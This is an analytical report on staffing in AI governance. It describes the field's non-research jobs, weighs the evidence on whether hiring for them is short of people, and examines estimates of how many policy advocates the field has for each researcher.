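# Building the AI governance workforce: non-research staff and the routes into policy roles

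## The AI governance field and the jobs in it that are not research

AI governance is the work of shaping the laws, institutions, standards and company practices that steer how people build and use advanced AI. For most of its short history, the field focused on training researchers, and its employers now report a shortage of other staff. GovAI, one of the oldest think tanks in the field, described an "urgent demand for non-research focused talent" in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), by which it meant operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals.

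GovAI began at Yale University in 2016 under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, became an academic centre at Oxford in 2018 and left in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. It has offices in London and Washington. Its researchers write analysis for governments and companies, and its talent team runs fellowships and courses for people who want to enter the field. GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, up from around 30 a year earlier, and spent $11.9 million. GovAI is small for a think tank, but other organisations ask it to recommend candidates for their vacancies, so its staff see more of the field's hiring than most. They also have a stake in the diagnosis, because training people is half of GovAI's purpose.

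### What the field covers and who the employers are

Dafoe's *Governing the AI Revolution* describes the governance problem as "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" so that advanced AI turns out well for people. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, uses nearly the same words in its recruiting notice *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, but adds laws to the list and drops "global". Neither wording limits the field to research. The work includes both figuring out what a good rule would be and getting a legislature or a company to adopt it.

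The term "AI governance" also covers corporate AI compliance, a larger and separate labour market in which staff check that their company's use of AI follows the law and internal rules. GovAI's statement is not about those jobs.

Employers in the field itself fall into roughly six groups. Think tanks publish research and brief officials on it, while advocacy groups campaign for particular measures. Government bodies include the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and the EU AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. AI companies hire people to deal with legislators and to write internal safety policies. Funders pay for much of the nonprofit work. Coefficient Giving's AI governance team directed more than $140 million in 2025. Training organisations recruit and prepare newcomers. The groups overlap, and GovAI, for example, belongs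 to two.

### What the jobs involve

The most detailed public descriptions of these jobs are advertisements and staff profiles. These present the work as employers want applicants to see it, but they are specific enough to tell the jobs apart.

Policy engagement means briefing, advising and negotiating with officials, legislators and companies. At a think tank, the job also involves advising colleagues. The *Policy Director* at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in Washington spends part of the week maintaining relationships in Congress and the federal agencies, and part advising researchers on which of their findings officials could use and how to frame them. The director also approves sensitive statements and decides which opportunities to pursue over the next six to twelve months. Researchers lead briefings on their own subjects, and the director has to draw on them without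 breaking up the time they need for research.

Companies hire for the same skills. OpenAI's *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs* manages relations with members of the House and Senate and their staff, helps with hearings and prepares the company's leaders for meetings with officials. Some employers have no separate job for this work. At GovAI, for example, "researchers do their own policy engagement". This is consistent with GovAI's list of scarce staff, which describes vacancies across the field.

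Advocates meet policymakers, as policy engagement staff do, but they argue for a conclusion already settled. GovAI's *Head of US Policy* has to ensure that colleagues act as "honest brokers" with policymakers, offering analysis that helps officials decide for themselves. ControlAI's *Policy Advisor* works for a campaign to prohibit what the group calls runaway machine intelligence. On a typical day, the advisor emails dozens of legislative staffers in the morning, supports a senior colleague's briefing over lunch, meets congressional offices in the afternoon and revises the briefing material in the evening. ControlAI warns applicants to expect dozens of refusals and tells those who mainly want to write reports that the job is not for them. Its American arm is a social welfare organisation, which can lobby without the limits US tax law sets on charities such as GovAI.

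Some advocacy is closer to conventional lobbying. The *Vice President of Government Affairs* at the AI Policy Network (AIPN) is the group's main contact for half of the Senate offices. The job includes tracking floor schedules, chances to amend bills, and markups (the sessions at which a committee rewrites a bill).

Communications staff put an organisation's case to journalists and the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Policy Communications Manager* covers issues including children's online safety, data centres and the effect of AI on jobs. The manager watches the news for openings, drafts statements, offers exclusives to national outlets and plans media campaigns with the colleagues who lobby and build coalitions. Timing matters because the group wants its commentary out first when a debate flares up.

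Operations covers hiring, finance, legal work, offices and other work that keeps an organisation running. In 2025 GovAI moved its main office from Oxford to London, completed an audit and built up its recruitment and personnel teams. It named 11 new operations staff, including two hiring specialists, an office manager, several executive assistants and a general counsel. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 over the same period. The figures are not quite comparable, because some of the operations hires may have replaced people who left, but they suggest how much support a growing research group needs.

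A chief of staff works closely with one senior leader. At Coefficient Giving, the AI governance team's chief of staff writes first drafts for the team's head, manages projects that involve several teams and runs hiring rounds from the job description to the final recommendation. People in the field often call chiefs of staff generalists, a term that also covers programme managers, project leads and founders.

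Programme managers design programmes as well as run them. GovAI's *Talent Program Manager* keeps track of who is in the field and what they are good at, refers candidates to employers and tries out new routes into the field, such as visits for senior professionals. The manager pilots each idea cheaply, writes up the result and recommends whether to continue.

Research managers support the people who do the research. GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* meets each of 10 to 15 fellows every week, holds them to goals and deadlines, and helps them look for their next job. Supervisors, who know the subject, give feedback on the research. Between cohorts, the manager grades applications, interviews candidates, recruits supervisors and books speakers. GovAI's *Research Manager* does a related job for the think tank's own researchers, starting with their induction.

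Grantmakers decide which projects a funder should pay for, and often find or create those projects themselves. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), Trevor Levin, who makes grants in AI policy, describes a recent Tuesday. He had a short meeting with his manager, spent an hour on a call with an applicant for a large grant, and spent a couple of hours on messages. After lunch he spoke to another funder about a possible joint investigation, agreed with a grantee on what would count as success, and spent two hours finishing a write-up for the decision-makers. His colleague Abbey Chaver, who works on AI security, divides her time about equally between meetings, research and writing. Grantmakers therefore do a good deal of research, but they do it to inform funding decisions.

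Advertised salaries show that employers regard most of these as professional posts.

| Job | Employer and place | Advertised yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Policy advisor (advocacy) | ControlAI, Washington | $90,000–160,000 |
| Policy communications manager | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Washington | $115,000–135,000 |
| Policy director (policy engagement) | IAPS, Washington | $141,000–180,000 |
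| Research manager for fellowships | GovAI, London | £83,000–105,000 |
| Talent programme manager | GovAI, London | £83,000–105,000 |

Policy development belongs with research, despite its name. It turns a goal into a concrete proposal for what a government or company should do. A policy developer might start with the aim of protecting advanced models from theft and end with a draft rule on which companies must secure them, to what standard, and which agency inspects. Somebody in policy engagement then takes the draft to the agency. In a small office one person may do both jobs, and the written products overlap. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, a strand for people heading into non-research jobs, gives policy memos as an example of a past project. Posts are therefore best classified by their main duty.

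### Why the field trained researchers first

A fellowship in this field is a short, paid training post. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* brought fellows to London for three months on a stipend of £12,000. Each fellow had a supervisor, spent the first two weeks exploring the field and choosing a question, and used the remaining time to produce a report, an article or similar work. The programme also offered seminars, sessions with experts and career advice. Research fellowships like this became the standard way into the field and came to outnumber programmes for any other kind of work.

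The early preference for research was deliberate. Carrick Flynn, who recruited for the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that housed GovAI's early work, explained the reasoning in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). Nobody yet knew what to ask governments for. Flynn could not say whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether a country should have a national AI laboratory, or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. Acting on a guess was risky because a legislature that has just passed a law at someone's urging will not readily pass its opposite. Policy implementation was therefore "mostly stalled" until strategic research advanced. The scarcest people were those who could break a vague, tangled question into parts that others could study, a skill Flynn called disentanglement. He advised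 most other people to build careers in influential places and be ready to act when the direction became clear.

Career advice repeated the argument. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a guide that borrowed Flynn's term, advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning and doing research "rather than pushing for a specific proposal", because it was easy to make things worse by accident. In its report on 2019, GovAI offered newcomers a fellowship, research posts, collaborations and visits for senior people. Habit probably also played a part, since GovAI was then a university centre, and such centres have experience training researchers.

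But Flynn also saw gaps outside research. His essay described operations as "badly neglected" and reported that the Future of Humanity Institute alone had four operations posts to fill within months. He also expected a rush of implementation work once research produced clear recommendations. He has since marked the essay as one he no longer endorses, but it remains a good record of why the field built its training in the order it did.

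### How the stated need widened

In a small set of interviews in 2023, hiring staff at research organisations, policy think tanks and AI companies said that they all wanted policy development researchers. They said opportunities to get policies adopted had become more frequent, but few candidates could both judge whether a policy was worth having and work out what particular officials would need to do to carry it out. Think tanks and companies also wanted people to manage stakeholders and build consensus, and companies wanted people to explain policies to their own colleagues. One research organisation, Rethink Priorities, had just hired a research manager after the lack of one had held back its growth.

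Those interviews describe only part of the field in 2023. The interviewees did not include advocacy groups, government bodies or funders, so the fact that no one mentioned campaigners or grantmakers is weak evidence that no one needed them.

Three years later the lists were longer. By autumn 2026 GovAI was looking for senior people as well as the staff named in its annual report. It wrote in an advertisement for a programme manager that much of what the field needs most is experienced people, such as operations and communications leads, research managers and policy advisors, who have the skills but often lack "AI governance context and a clear route in". IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* also has an applied track, open to people from government, events, operations and grantmaking. Kairos, which runs training programmes in AI safety, a wider field that includes technical research,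 argued in April 2026 that the biggest gap in that field had shifted from researchers to generalists.

Funders reported the same problem. Coefficient Giving told applicants in 2026 that "our biggest constraint is people, not funding". According to its recruiting appeal *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker on its AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Funders also need organisations able to spend more money. By November 2026 GovAI was offering would-be founders a year's salary and $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders.

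Nearly all of these statements come from organisations that were hiring or filling programme places at the time. The statements may still be right, but an employer looking for applicants has an incentive to call the need urgent. Researchers were also still in demand. GovAI planned to enlarge its research team by 25 to 50 per cent during 2026. When it advertised for a Head of US Policy, it said the largest constraint on its plans for Washington was the lack of someone to lead that work, much of which was research.

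## Is there a shortage? What the surveys, counts and interviews show

Economists usually speak of a labour shortage when employers cannot find enough people able and willing to do a job at the pay on offer. A shortage in AI governance should show up as empty posts, searches that run for months, employers bidding up pay, and few applicants who are good enough. But most of these signs can also appear when the field has a filter, meaning that capable people apply and employers turn them away. Training more people would ease a shortage, but with a filter it would mostly add to the number of capable people waiting for a job.

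Very little of the evidence concerns governance alone. The broadest review is Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026). In late April 2026, while on a fellowship for people who organise and recruit for the field, Żurek collected every post and document she could find from about three years of writing on hiring in AI safety. She found "close to zero information" in public on what policy and governance organisations need. The fullest source was the 2023 interviews in which employers asked for policy development researchers, and she warned that the situation might have changed since. Much of the rest came from a few frequent publishers, chiefly one research-training programme and the grantmakers at Coefficient Giving.

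### What employers and leaders report

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, which runs a workspace for people in AI safety, published the figures that other organisations repeat. They drew on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. They wrote that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements. They said the hardest posts to fill were those for generalists, founders, communications staff, chiefs of staff, and senior operations people who also know a subject such as cybersecurity or policy.

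Kairos and Constellation say the zero-to-five range rests on their experience and on anecdotes from organisations in their networks. It is not a count of hiring rounds. Even so, others have begun to repeat it as an established finding. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, cites two analyses that "converge on the same diagnosis" in its notice for an online event, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*. The next sentence of the notice repeats Kairos and Constellation's almost word for word, so it is not a second measurement.

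The largest survey is *Survey results* (2025), by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which heard from 38 people running organisations that work on advanced AI. They had trouble hiring chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The write-up is a newsletter for job hunters and does not say how many people gave each answer. Respondents thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty for an AI policy post, and several said that a short course or fellowship could give an otherwise skilled person enough background for jobs outside technical research.

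MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and reported on governance separately. The main gap in governance was people with both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or what regulatory mechanisms are available. This is the most specific published finding on governance hiring, although most of the interviews were about technical work.

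BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* draws on conversations with hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. The managers wanted people who could lead work without supervision and who cared about the risks of AI. BlueDot's composite profile of a policy lead describes someone who has worked directly with government, has contacts there and can turn technical research into clear memos.

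These four exercises drew on about 100 people in total, though some leaders probably took part in more than one because the field is small. All four report that experienced people who can work alone are hard to find, but none reports how long posts stayed open, how many offers candidates declined, or what happened to rejected applicants.

People also cite another survey without its context. One argument that circulated in 2025 was that AI safety trains too many researchers. It relied on a survey of 25 leaders who ranked leadership, policy expertise and media skills among the most valuable to recruit for. The survey, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, covered people attending a meeting for leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and works on global health and animal welfare as well as AI. They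 were asked which skills would be most valuable to recruit for across the whole movement over five years. On a scale of one to seven, they rated leadership and strategy 6.8 on average and philosophical training 3.0. They would have given AI work about 27 per cent of the movement's resources.

Rethink Priorities cautioned readers against relying on the results. The forum's organisers had chosen attendees with branding and funding decisions in mind, and the attendees had half an hour to answer. A skill can also be valuable without being scarce. The survey is therefore good evidence that leaders of a broad movement value managers highly, but weak evidence about how hard it is for an AI governance think tank to hire one.

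Low response rates add to the uncertainty, partly because leaders who are struggling to fill a post have more reason to reply than those who have just filled one. Rethink Priorities sent a shorter version of its questions to other organisations and got seven replies. A year earlier, the organisers of the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum sent questions about talent bottlenecks to 54 AI safety experts, and 19 answered.

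### Trainees, staff and the ratio between them

Kairos and Constellation expected about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven fellowships for other kinds of work to train around 300. That is roughly seven or eight research trainees for each non-research trainee. An informal count in 2025 found more than 20 full-time fellowships, three of them for non-researchers. The number of non-research programmes may be rising, though the two counts may also have used different criteria.

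The training ratio shows a shortage of non-research staff only if training is more tilted towards research than the jobs are. Kairos and Constellation also estimated that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety today, compared with a few thousand researchers. If "a few" means the same number in both cases, the field has ten researchers for every non-research worker. Training would then be slightly less tilted towards research than the field is, and non-research staff would slowly become a larger share of it, other things being equal. With 2,000 researchers and 500 others, the ratio would be four to one and the training would look badly skewed. With 5,000 and 200, it would be 25 to one. The estimates are too rough to establish which of these cases is right.

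The ratio indicates a shortage only if the field started with too few non-research staff. Kairos and Constellation believe it did. They argue that good policy and technical ideas now outnumber the people able to get governments and companies to act on them, and that each additional researcher adds less than before. This judgement about strategy might well be correct, but counting fellowships cannot confirm it.

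The available headcounts also disagree. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the whole field at about 1,100 full-time staff, 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. Each organisation's figure is, by the author's own description, an intuitive guess, made after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The analysis classifies whole organisations as technical or non-technical, so its figures don't separate researchers from other staff. For example, all 40 people listed at GovAI count as non-technical, whether they do research or run the office. The staff of MATS and Constellation count as technical, although much of their work is running programmes and a workspace. One reader inferred from earlier revisions that the total could be 50 to 100 per cent too low. Even a doubled total of 2,200 is hard to reconcile with a count of a few thousand researchers.

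By the same headcount, the field has perhaps 1,100 jobs, yet the training figures imply that 2,000 to 2,500 people pass through research fellowships in a single year. Many of them presumably never find work in the field. Others are counted more than once, since researchers usually go through several programmes before their first job, according to Kairos and Constellation. A count of individual people would probably give a lower ratio than seven or eight to one.

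The figure for the non-research side is also inflated. In April 2026, the main options for people who wanted to organise and recruit for the field were Kairos's Pathfinder programme and a few places on another fellowship, and most Pathfinder participants still intended to become researchers. Kairos and Constellation estimated that these routes led to only five to ten hires a year. That estimate supports their case better than the ratio does, because it concerns people who got jobs.

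Policy programmes are also hard to classify. Żurek counted 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy, and guessed that their combined output was in the mid-hundreds each year. Some train researchers, while others lead to government offices. Moving one large programme from one category to the other would change the ratio noticeably. The counts are also becoming outdated. Kairos and Constellation opened a residency for 15 to 30 generalists in June 2026, and IAPS is recruiting for an applied track in spring 2027.

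### What the vacancies show

Job advertisements are a useful check on leaders' impressions, because employers have to decide what they want before advertising. Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers AI safety and security posts that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Each post has one or more tags for the main skills it requires. The research tag appeared on 43 per cent of posts, policy on 24 per cent, operations on 19 per cent, management on 14 per cent and outreach on 7 per cent. The operations figure is probably closer to 15 per cent, because the tag also covered strategy until mid-2024.

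The breakdown by employer comes closest to separating governance from technical work. The last column of the table gives the number of posts tagged for policy, minus those that carry both tags.

| Employer | Posts | Research | Policy | Policy without research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | 386 | 48% | 55% | 38% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 47% | 30% | 13% |
| Universities | 229 | 86% | 22% | 2% |
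| AI companies | 645 | 37% | 14% | not given |
| All posts | 3,654 | 43% | 24% | 13% |

Demand for policy staff who do not need research skills was much higher in public bodies than in nonprofits. More than half of the public posts were at the UK's AI Security Institute, so this difference may partly reflect one employer. Nonprofits had the most demand for outreach skills, which appeared in 21 per cent of their posts. Of 349 leadership posts across all employer types, 52 per cent called for management skills and 34 per cent for policy skills, but only 9 per cent for research skills.

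Compared with the training figures, these numbers suggest a mismatch. Nearly nine in ten trainees are on research programmes, but fewer than half of the advertised posts call for research skills. However, the comparison makes the case for generalists look stronger than it is, because many of the remaining posts are for software engineers and information security specialists. It also doesn't measure how hard posts are to fill, since an advertisement that drew 50 excellent candidates counts the same as one that drew none. The board leaves out posts that employers fill privately, and Żurek thinks senior posts are heavily underrepresented for this reason.

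*The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026), a smaller count, looked at the seniority of 69 posts open on 17 June 2026, taken directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations. Only 6 per cent, about four posts, were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had titles such as director, principal or chief of staff. Eleven posts stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four. A one-day count over-represents posts that take a long time to fill, because they stay open longer. If senior posts take longer to fill, the count would overstate their share of hiring, but the delay would also be a sign that senior people are hard to find. Either way, someone who had just finished a first fellowship could have applied for few of these posts.

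Neither count measures supply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has measured it for a different workforce, the people who build AI systems. It trained a classifier to identify American advertisements for these jobs from January 2010 to February 2026, finding about 1.6 million, and estimated the number of people doing such work from a separate set of employee profiles. The AI governance workforce is far too small for a study on that scale, but it has few enough employers to survey by hand.

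### Do employers lack applicants or turn them away?

One team has interviewed people on both sides of the job market. In its first round, in 2026, it approached about 20 organisations, mostly in governance and field-building. It completed seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written response. Personal connections were the most common hiring channel, and several participants said open hiring rounds had worked poorly. One person who matches candidates with employers said about half the posts they handled in a year were close to operations.

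One leader disagreed, saying that hiring was not among the top problems at their small, established research organisation and that a referral had resolved its latest difficulty in operations. A single account cannot refute the others, but it fits a pattern in which well-connected employers fill their posts quietly while the rest report a crisis. So some of the gap may be local and temporary, opening when someone leaves and closing when a colleague recommends a replacement.

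The second round, *New talent is coming to AI safety*, added 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and recruiters. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in each hiring round who looked ready for the next stage. Yet interviewees described posts that stayed empty for months, and employers who said openly that they would rather leave a post vacant than risk a bad hire. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests, for a job managing a small team.

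Part of the gap between twenty promising candidates per round and zero to five exists because candidates can look better on paper than they turn out to be. A recruiter in the same study described applicants who could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs, and one organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials. The rest may come from what each employer means by "qualified". Kairos and Constellation required each candidate to combine strong mission alignment, meaningful knowledge of AI safety and general competence.

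Suppose 400 people apply for a post. Half are competent, a fifth know enough about AI safety and a tenth strongly share the employer's aims. If these traits are unrelated, only four applicants have all three. In practice the traits probably go together to some extent, so more would qualify. With only four, the employer would see a shortage, while the 196 competent applicants it rejected would blame its selection criteria. Who is right depends on whether the job needs all three traits, which people in the field dispute.

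Kairos and Constellation partly answer the objection. They accept that organisations can usually hire outside professionals for finance, legal and personnel work, but argue that in programme management, recruitment and general project work, staff without background knowledge miss opportunities that an insider would notice. If they are right, the shortage covers only some operations roles, and the lack of a fellowship should not make it hard to find an accountant, for example.

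A shortage of senior staff can also keep juniors from being hired. MATS found that technical organisations lacked senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired only people who could work independently from the start. Because they could not risk mistakes, they relied on having worked with a candidate before or on the word of a trusted colleague. The interviewees were talking about research, but the same reasoning applies to non-research staff. A think tank with no experienced head of operations has nobody to teach a junior operations assistant, so a larger pool of juniors would not help it much until it had hired that head.

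Such caution can mean forgoing a valuable hire. Leaders surveyed by Rethink Priorities valued a senior hire at $1.45 million more, on average, than leaving the post empty, and their first choice at about $455,000 more than their second. On those figures, a second-choice senior hire is worth nearly $1 million more than no hire. The case is weaker for junior posts, where the median respondent valued a second-choice hire at $95,000, which may be about what the hire costs. Respondents found these questions confusing, and their answers typically differed by a factor of 100 or more, so the figures are only a rough guide. They do suggest that holding a senior post open for months to find somebody slightly better is a poor bargain, unless the available candidates would do harm.

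The interview evidence for a filter has several weaknesses. Most of the job seekers in *New talent is coming to AI safety* came forward after the first article invited people to describe their attempts to enter the field, and anyone who had entered easily had less reason to respond. The interviewers were also trying to enter the field, and began with the idea of setting up a fellowship for generalists. Rejected applicants usually cannot tell whether the employer made an error or chose somebody better. Employers could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing a few figures for each hiring round, such as how many people passed the work test, how long the search took and how many candidates declined an offer because of pay.

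### Low pay and unclear jobs

Employers can also create a shortage by paying too little. The organisations that BlueDot Impact consulted had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of large technology companies. An experienced communications director or government affairs specialist may not apply for such a post. The 670 applications for one job show that pay does not deter people in general, but they are little evidence about the senior people whom employers most want. Still, at least three of the interviewees in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had left stable, well-paid jobs to try to move into the field, and three others who could afford to do so knew people who could not.

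None of these surveys and counts tracks pay over time, which would help show whether there is a shortage, since employers who compete for scarce staff tend to raise their offers. Żurek observes that technical posts typically pay better than field-building ones, and that leading an organisation often pays no more than technical research. If employers were bidding hardest for managers and organisers, one would expect those roles to pay more, but there could still be a shortage. Technical researchers can work for AI companies instead, which pushes up their pay whether or not nonprofits are short of them, and nonprofits may lack the budget to raise other salaries to match.

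Unclear job descriptions are easier to correct. In the second interview study, five interviewees from other sectors described advertisements that combined several unrelated functions in one post. Four had seen job titles and terms with no standard equivalent elsewhere, which makes a post hard for a specialist to find. Eight accounts described interviewers who were still learning how to assess the function they were hiring for. In one case, an employer set a work test for a different skill from the main one in its job description. A post that combines event planning, fundraising and research support will have few qualified applicants in any labour market. An employer who suspects this problem could split the advertisement in two and compare the applicants.

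### Who reports the need

Like GovAI, most of the organisations behind this evidence run programmes that a shortage would justify. Kairos and Constellation published their diagnosis in the announcement of a residency whose applications closed that month. BlueDot recommends its own course for gaining background knowledge, and MATS was seeking donations for its next cohort. All of them place people in jobs and hear from employers every week, so they had reason to notice a real need, but they also had reason to describe it in terms that matched what they were about to offer.

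Some of them are also employers. Kairos had three employees until the spring of 2026. It later reported that it had doubled in size in six months, planned to double again in the next six and was hiring for ten posts. Its demand for staff is clearly real, but it is also managing to hire. Żurek reports that the funder Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. She suspects that teams growing this fast may be limited by how many newcomers they can absorb without losing quality, in which case more candidates would make little difference in the short run.

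Roundtables held in 2024 by CSET, which is not one of these programmes, produced a similar finding. Participants soon agreed that the United States government needed more than technical specialists. CSET's *Government as an Employer of AI Talent* lists a need for programme managers, strategists and policy analysts who understand AI. The discussion covered every use of AI in government, so it does not show how many more people are needed for work on advanced AI in particular.

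### Limits on who can apply in governance

Hiring managers cannot waive some of the requirements for governance jobs. Żurek points out that people who work on American policy usually have to live in Washington or spend long periods there, and that work on EU policy generally means Brussels. Some public posts require citizenship or a security clearance, and others a degree in law or policy. These requirements probably explain why the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey singled out European citizens with knowledge of AI as hard to find.

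Experience of government is scarce for a similar reason. MATS heard that much of what a governance hire needs to know is tacit, such as when a proposal has a chance and how to work with both parties, and that people learn it by working in government. A reading course can't teach it quickly. Hiring managers told MATS, 80,000 Hours and BlueDot that they needed people with policy or government experience, so a shortage is more plausible here than for generalists overall. But the 80,000 Hours respondents thought one to three years would be enough, so a placement or an early job in government could provide it.

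Most of the governance fellowships that Żurek identified had plenty of applications, but at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for. She thinks this may mean that too few applicants met the basic requirements. It could equally mean that the selectors set their requirements too high, and she believes that programmes in both technical and governance work are losing promising people who could have met the standard.

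## How many policy advocates the field needs for each researcher

People in the field quote figures published in 2025 by Jason Green-Lowe, who at the time ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that pressed Congress to license advanced AI. He estimated that AI governance in the United States had 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He argued that advocates should outnumber researchers.

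### How Green-Lowe counted

Green-Lowe counted staff using the websites of organisations he knew from three years in the field, and some information from LinkedIn. He classed people with titles such as researcher, fellow or policy analyst as researchers. Advocates included campaigners and people in government relations, communications or engagement. He divided managers between the two groups according to what their teams did, and counted anyone who seemed to spend half their time on AI governance as half a person.

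Green-Lowe divided operations and fundraising staff between researchers and advocates in proportion to each organisation's work, so an office manager at a pure research institute counts as a researcher. This rule can inflate the research figure considerably. He counted 32 research posts at GovAI, nearly twice as many as GovAI listed at the end of 2025. GovAI is British and outside his American total, but he applied the same rule to the think tanks inside it. The 3.6 ratio therefore compares research organisations with advocacy organisations more than it compares researchers with advocates.

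Green-Lowe left out government employees, most students, professors with no tie to a policy institute, technical alignment researchers, and organisations that recruit, train or raise money for the field. He also left out people who want companies to make all decisions about AI without any coordination. He omitted CAIP's own ten staff, because he expected them to lose their jobs, and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which mostly studies trends in AI. Counting CAIP's ten as advocates lowers the ratio of researchers to advocates to 3.1, and counting Epoch's 22 as researchers raises it to 4.0. With both changes it is 3.4, so these two omissions make little difference. Green-Lowe gave a range of three to four.

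He also adjusted for researchers who do some advocacy, assuming that 200 researchers spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective per hour as professionals. That removes 20 researchers and adds 10 advocates, for a ratio of about 180 to 65, or nearly three to one. The result depends heavily on those two guesses. If researchers spent 30 per cent of their time on advocacy and did it as well as professionals, the ratio would be about 142 to 117.

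Readers cannot check his classifications unless he shows them the list of names, which he did not publish but offered to share with people who had a good reason to see it. He withheld it because some organisations prefer not to be known for working on catastrophic risk, and because he feared that a public list would distract from his argument. He also had a stake in the result, since most of the institutions that fund AI safety had turned CAIP down, and it closed later in 2025 for lack of money. But he did not settle every doubtful case in his own favour, since leaving out Epoch and the British researchers made the imbalance look smaller.

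In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026) repeats the 3.6 figure and proposes one advocate for each researcher, or even three. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk, and tells readers to discount his view for that reason. He also estimates that about a fifth of the 500 or so non-technical staff in AI safety worldwide are "knocking on doors". Green-Lowe's American count has the same share of advocates, so Segerie appears to have applied that estimate to the whole world.

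### The argument for more advocates than researchers

Green-Lowe argues that an AI developer that releases a model early keeps most of the profit and bears little of the harm if something goes wrong. He thinks people already understand this problem well enough, and that solving it takes political effort. He then ranks each kind of work by how many steps it is from changing developers' incentives.

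| Steps removed | Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government decisions | Passing a law that penalises reckless developers |
| 1 | Persuading the people who decide | Giving a member of Congress questions for a hearing |
| 2 | Drafting, polling and political research | Writing a model bill |
| 3 | Commenting on proposals or suggesting new ones | Arguing about where a legal threshold should be |
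| 4 | General analysis | Cataloguing the risks of advanced AI |

Work at each level has an effect only through the level before it. A paper that proposes monitoring large computing clusters has no effect until someone drafts a bill, someone else shows it to legislators and they pass it. The value of supporting work therefore depends on how many people it supports. Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor is worth having in a crew of a thousand, but a crew of two would build more houses if both hammered. Because the field had fewer than 60 advocates to support, he thought it had far too many people at levels three and four. He would assign perhaps 10 or 20 per cent of the workforce to drafting.

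His experience in Congress supports part of this. In December 2024 he met people from at least five offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Another official asked for material explaining what a data centre is. Advocates can fill such gaps through conversation, without new research.

The step from ranking to headcount is weaker, because the number of people each level needs also depends on how long its work takes. A legal analysis that occupies two researchers for a year may support a single month of meetings. The rule that inner levels should be larger would also require more officials working on AI than advocates, and Green-Lowe left officials out of his count. He also distinguishes between kinds of research, and wants more policy development, such as the drafting of model bills. He urged researchers who did not want to become advocates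 to write drafts instead of theory, and to spend 5 per cent of the time a paper took on getting it to somebody with authority.

### What two simple models imply

A simple model shows which assumptions Green-Lowe's conclusion needs. It is only an illustration, and apart from his totals the numbers are invented.

Suppose a field of N staff has A advocates and R researchers, and each researcher makes every advocate more effective by a fraction k. The field's output is then A × (1 + kR). Moving one researcher into advocacy adds roughly 1 + kR to the output and takes away kA. Such moves raise output until advocates outnumber researchers by 1/k, so the best A is (N + 1/k)/2, or N if that is smaller. Advocates should therefore be at least half the field, whatever the value of k.

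Green-Lowe's totals give about 258 advocates and researchers combined. If each researcher makes every advocate 1 per cent more effective, the best split is 179 advocates and 79 researchers. The field would then have the same output as 321 advocates working without any research, compared with 169 at the split he found. If the gain per researcher is less than about 0.4 per cent, everyone should be an advocate.

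But this formula's answer follows from its assumptions. It assumes that advocates get something done with no research behind them, that researchers achieve nothing without advocates, and that the two-hundredth advocate is as useful as the first. If instead each group is useless without the other and both have diminishing returns, a standard formula for output is A^a × R^b, where a 1 per cent increase in advocates raises output by about a per cent and a 1 per cent increase in researchers raises it by about b per cent. The best ratio of advocates to researchers is then a to b. If b is twice a, there should be two researchers for each advocate.

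| Assumption | Best split, advocates to researchers | Gain over the 2025 split |
|---|---|---|
| A(1 + kR), k = 0.01 | 179 to 79 | 90% |
| A(1 + kR), k = 0.1 | 134 to 124 | 52% |
| A^a × R^b, a = b = 1/2 | 129 to 129 | 22% |
| A^a × R^b, a = 1/3, b = 2/3 | 86 to 172 | 4% |

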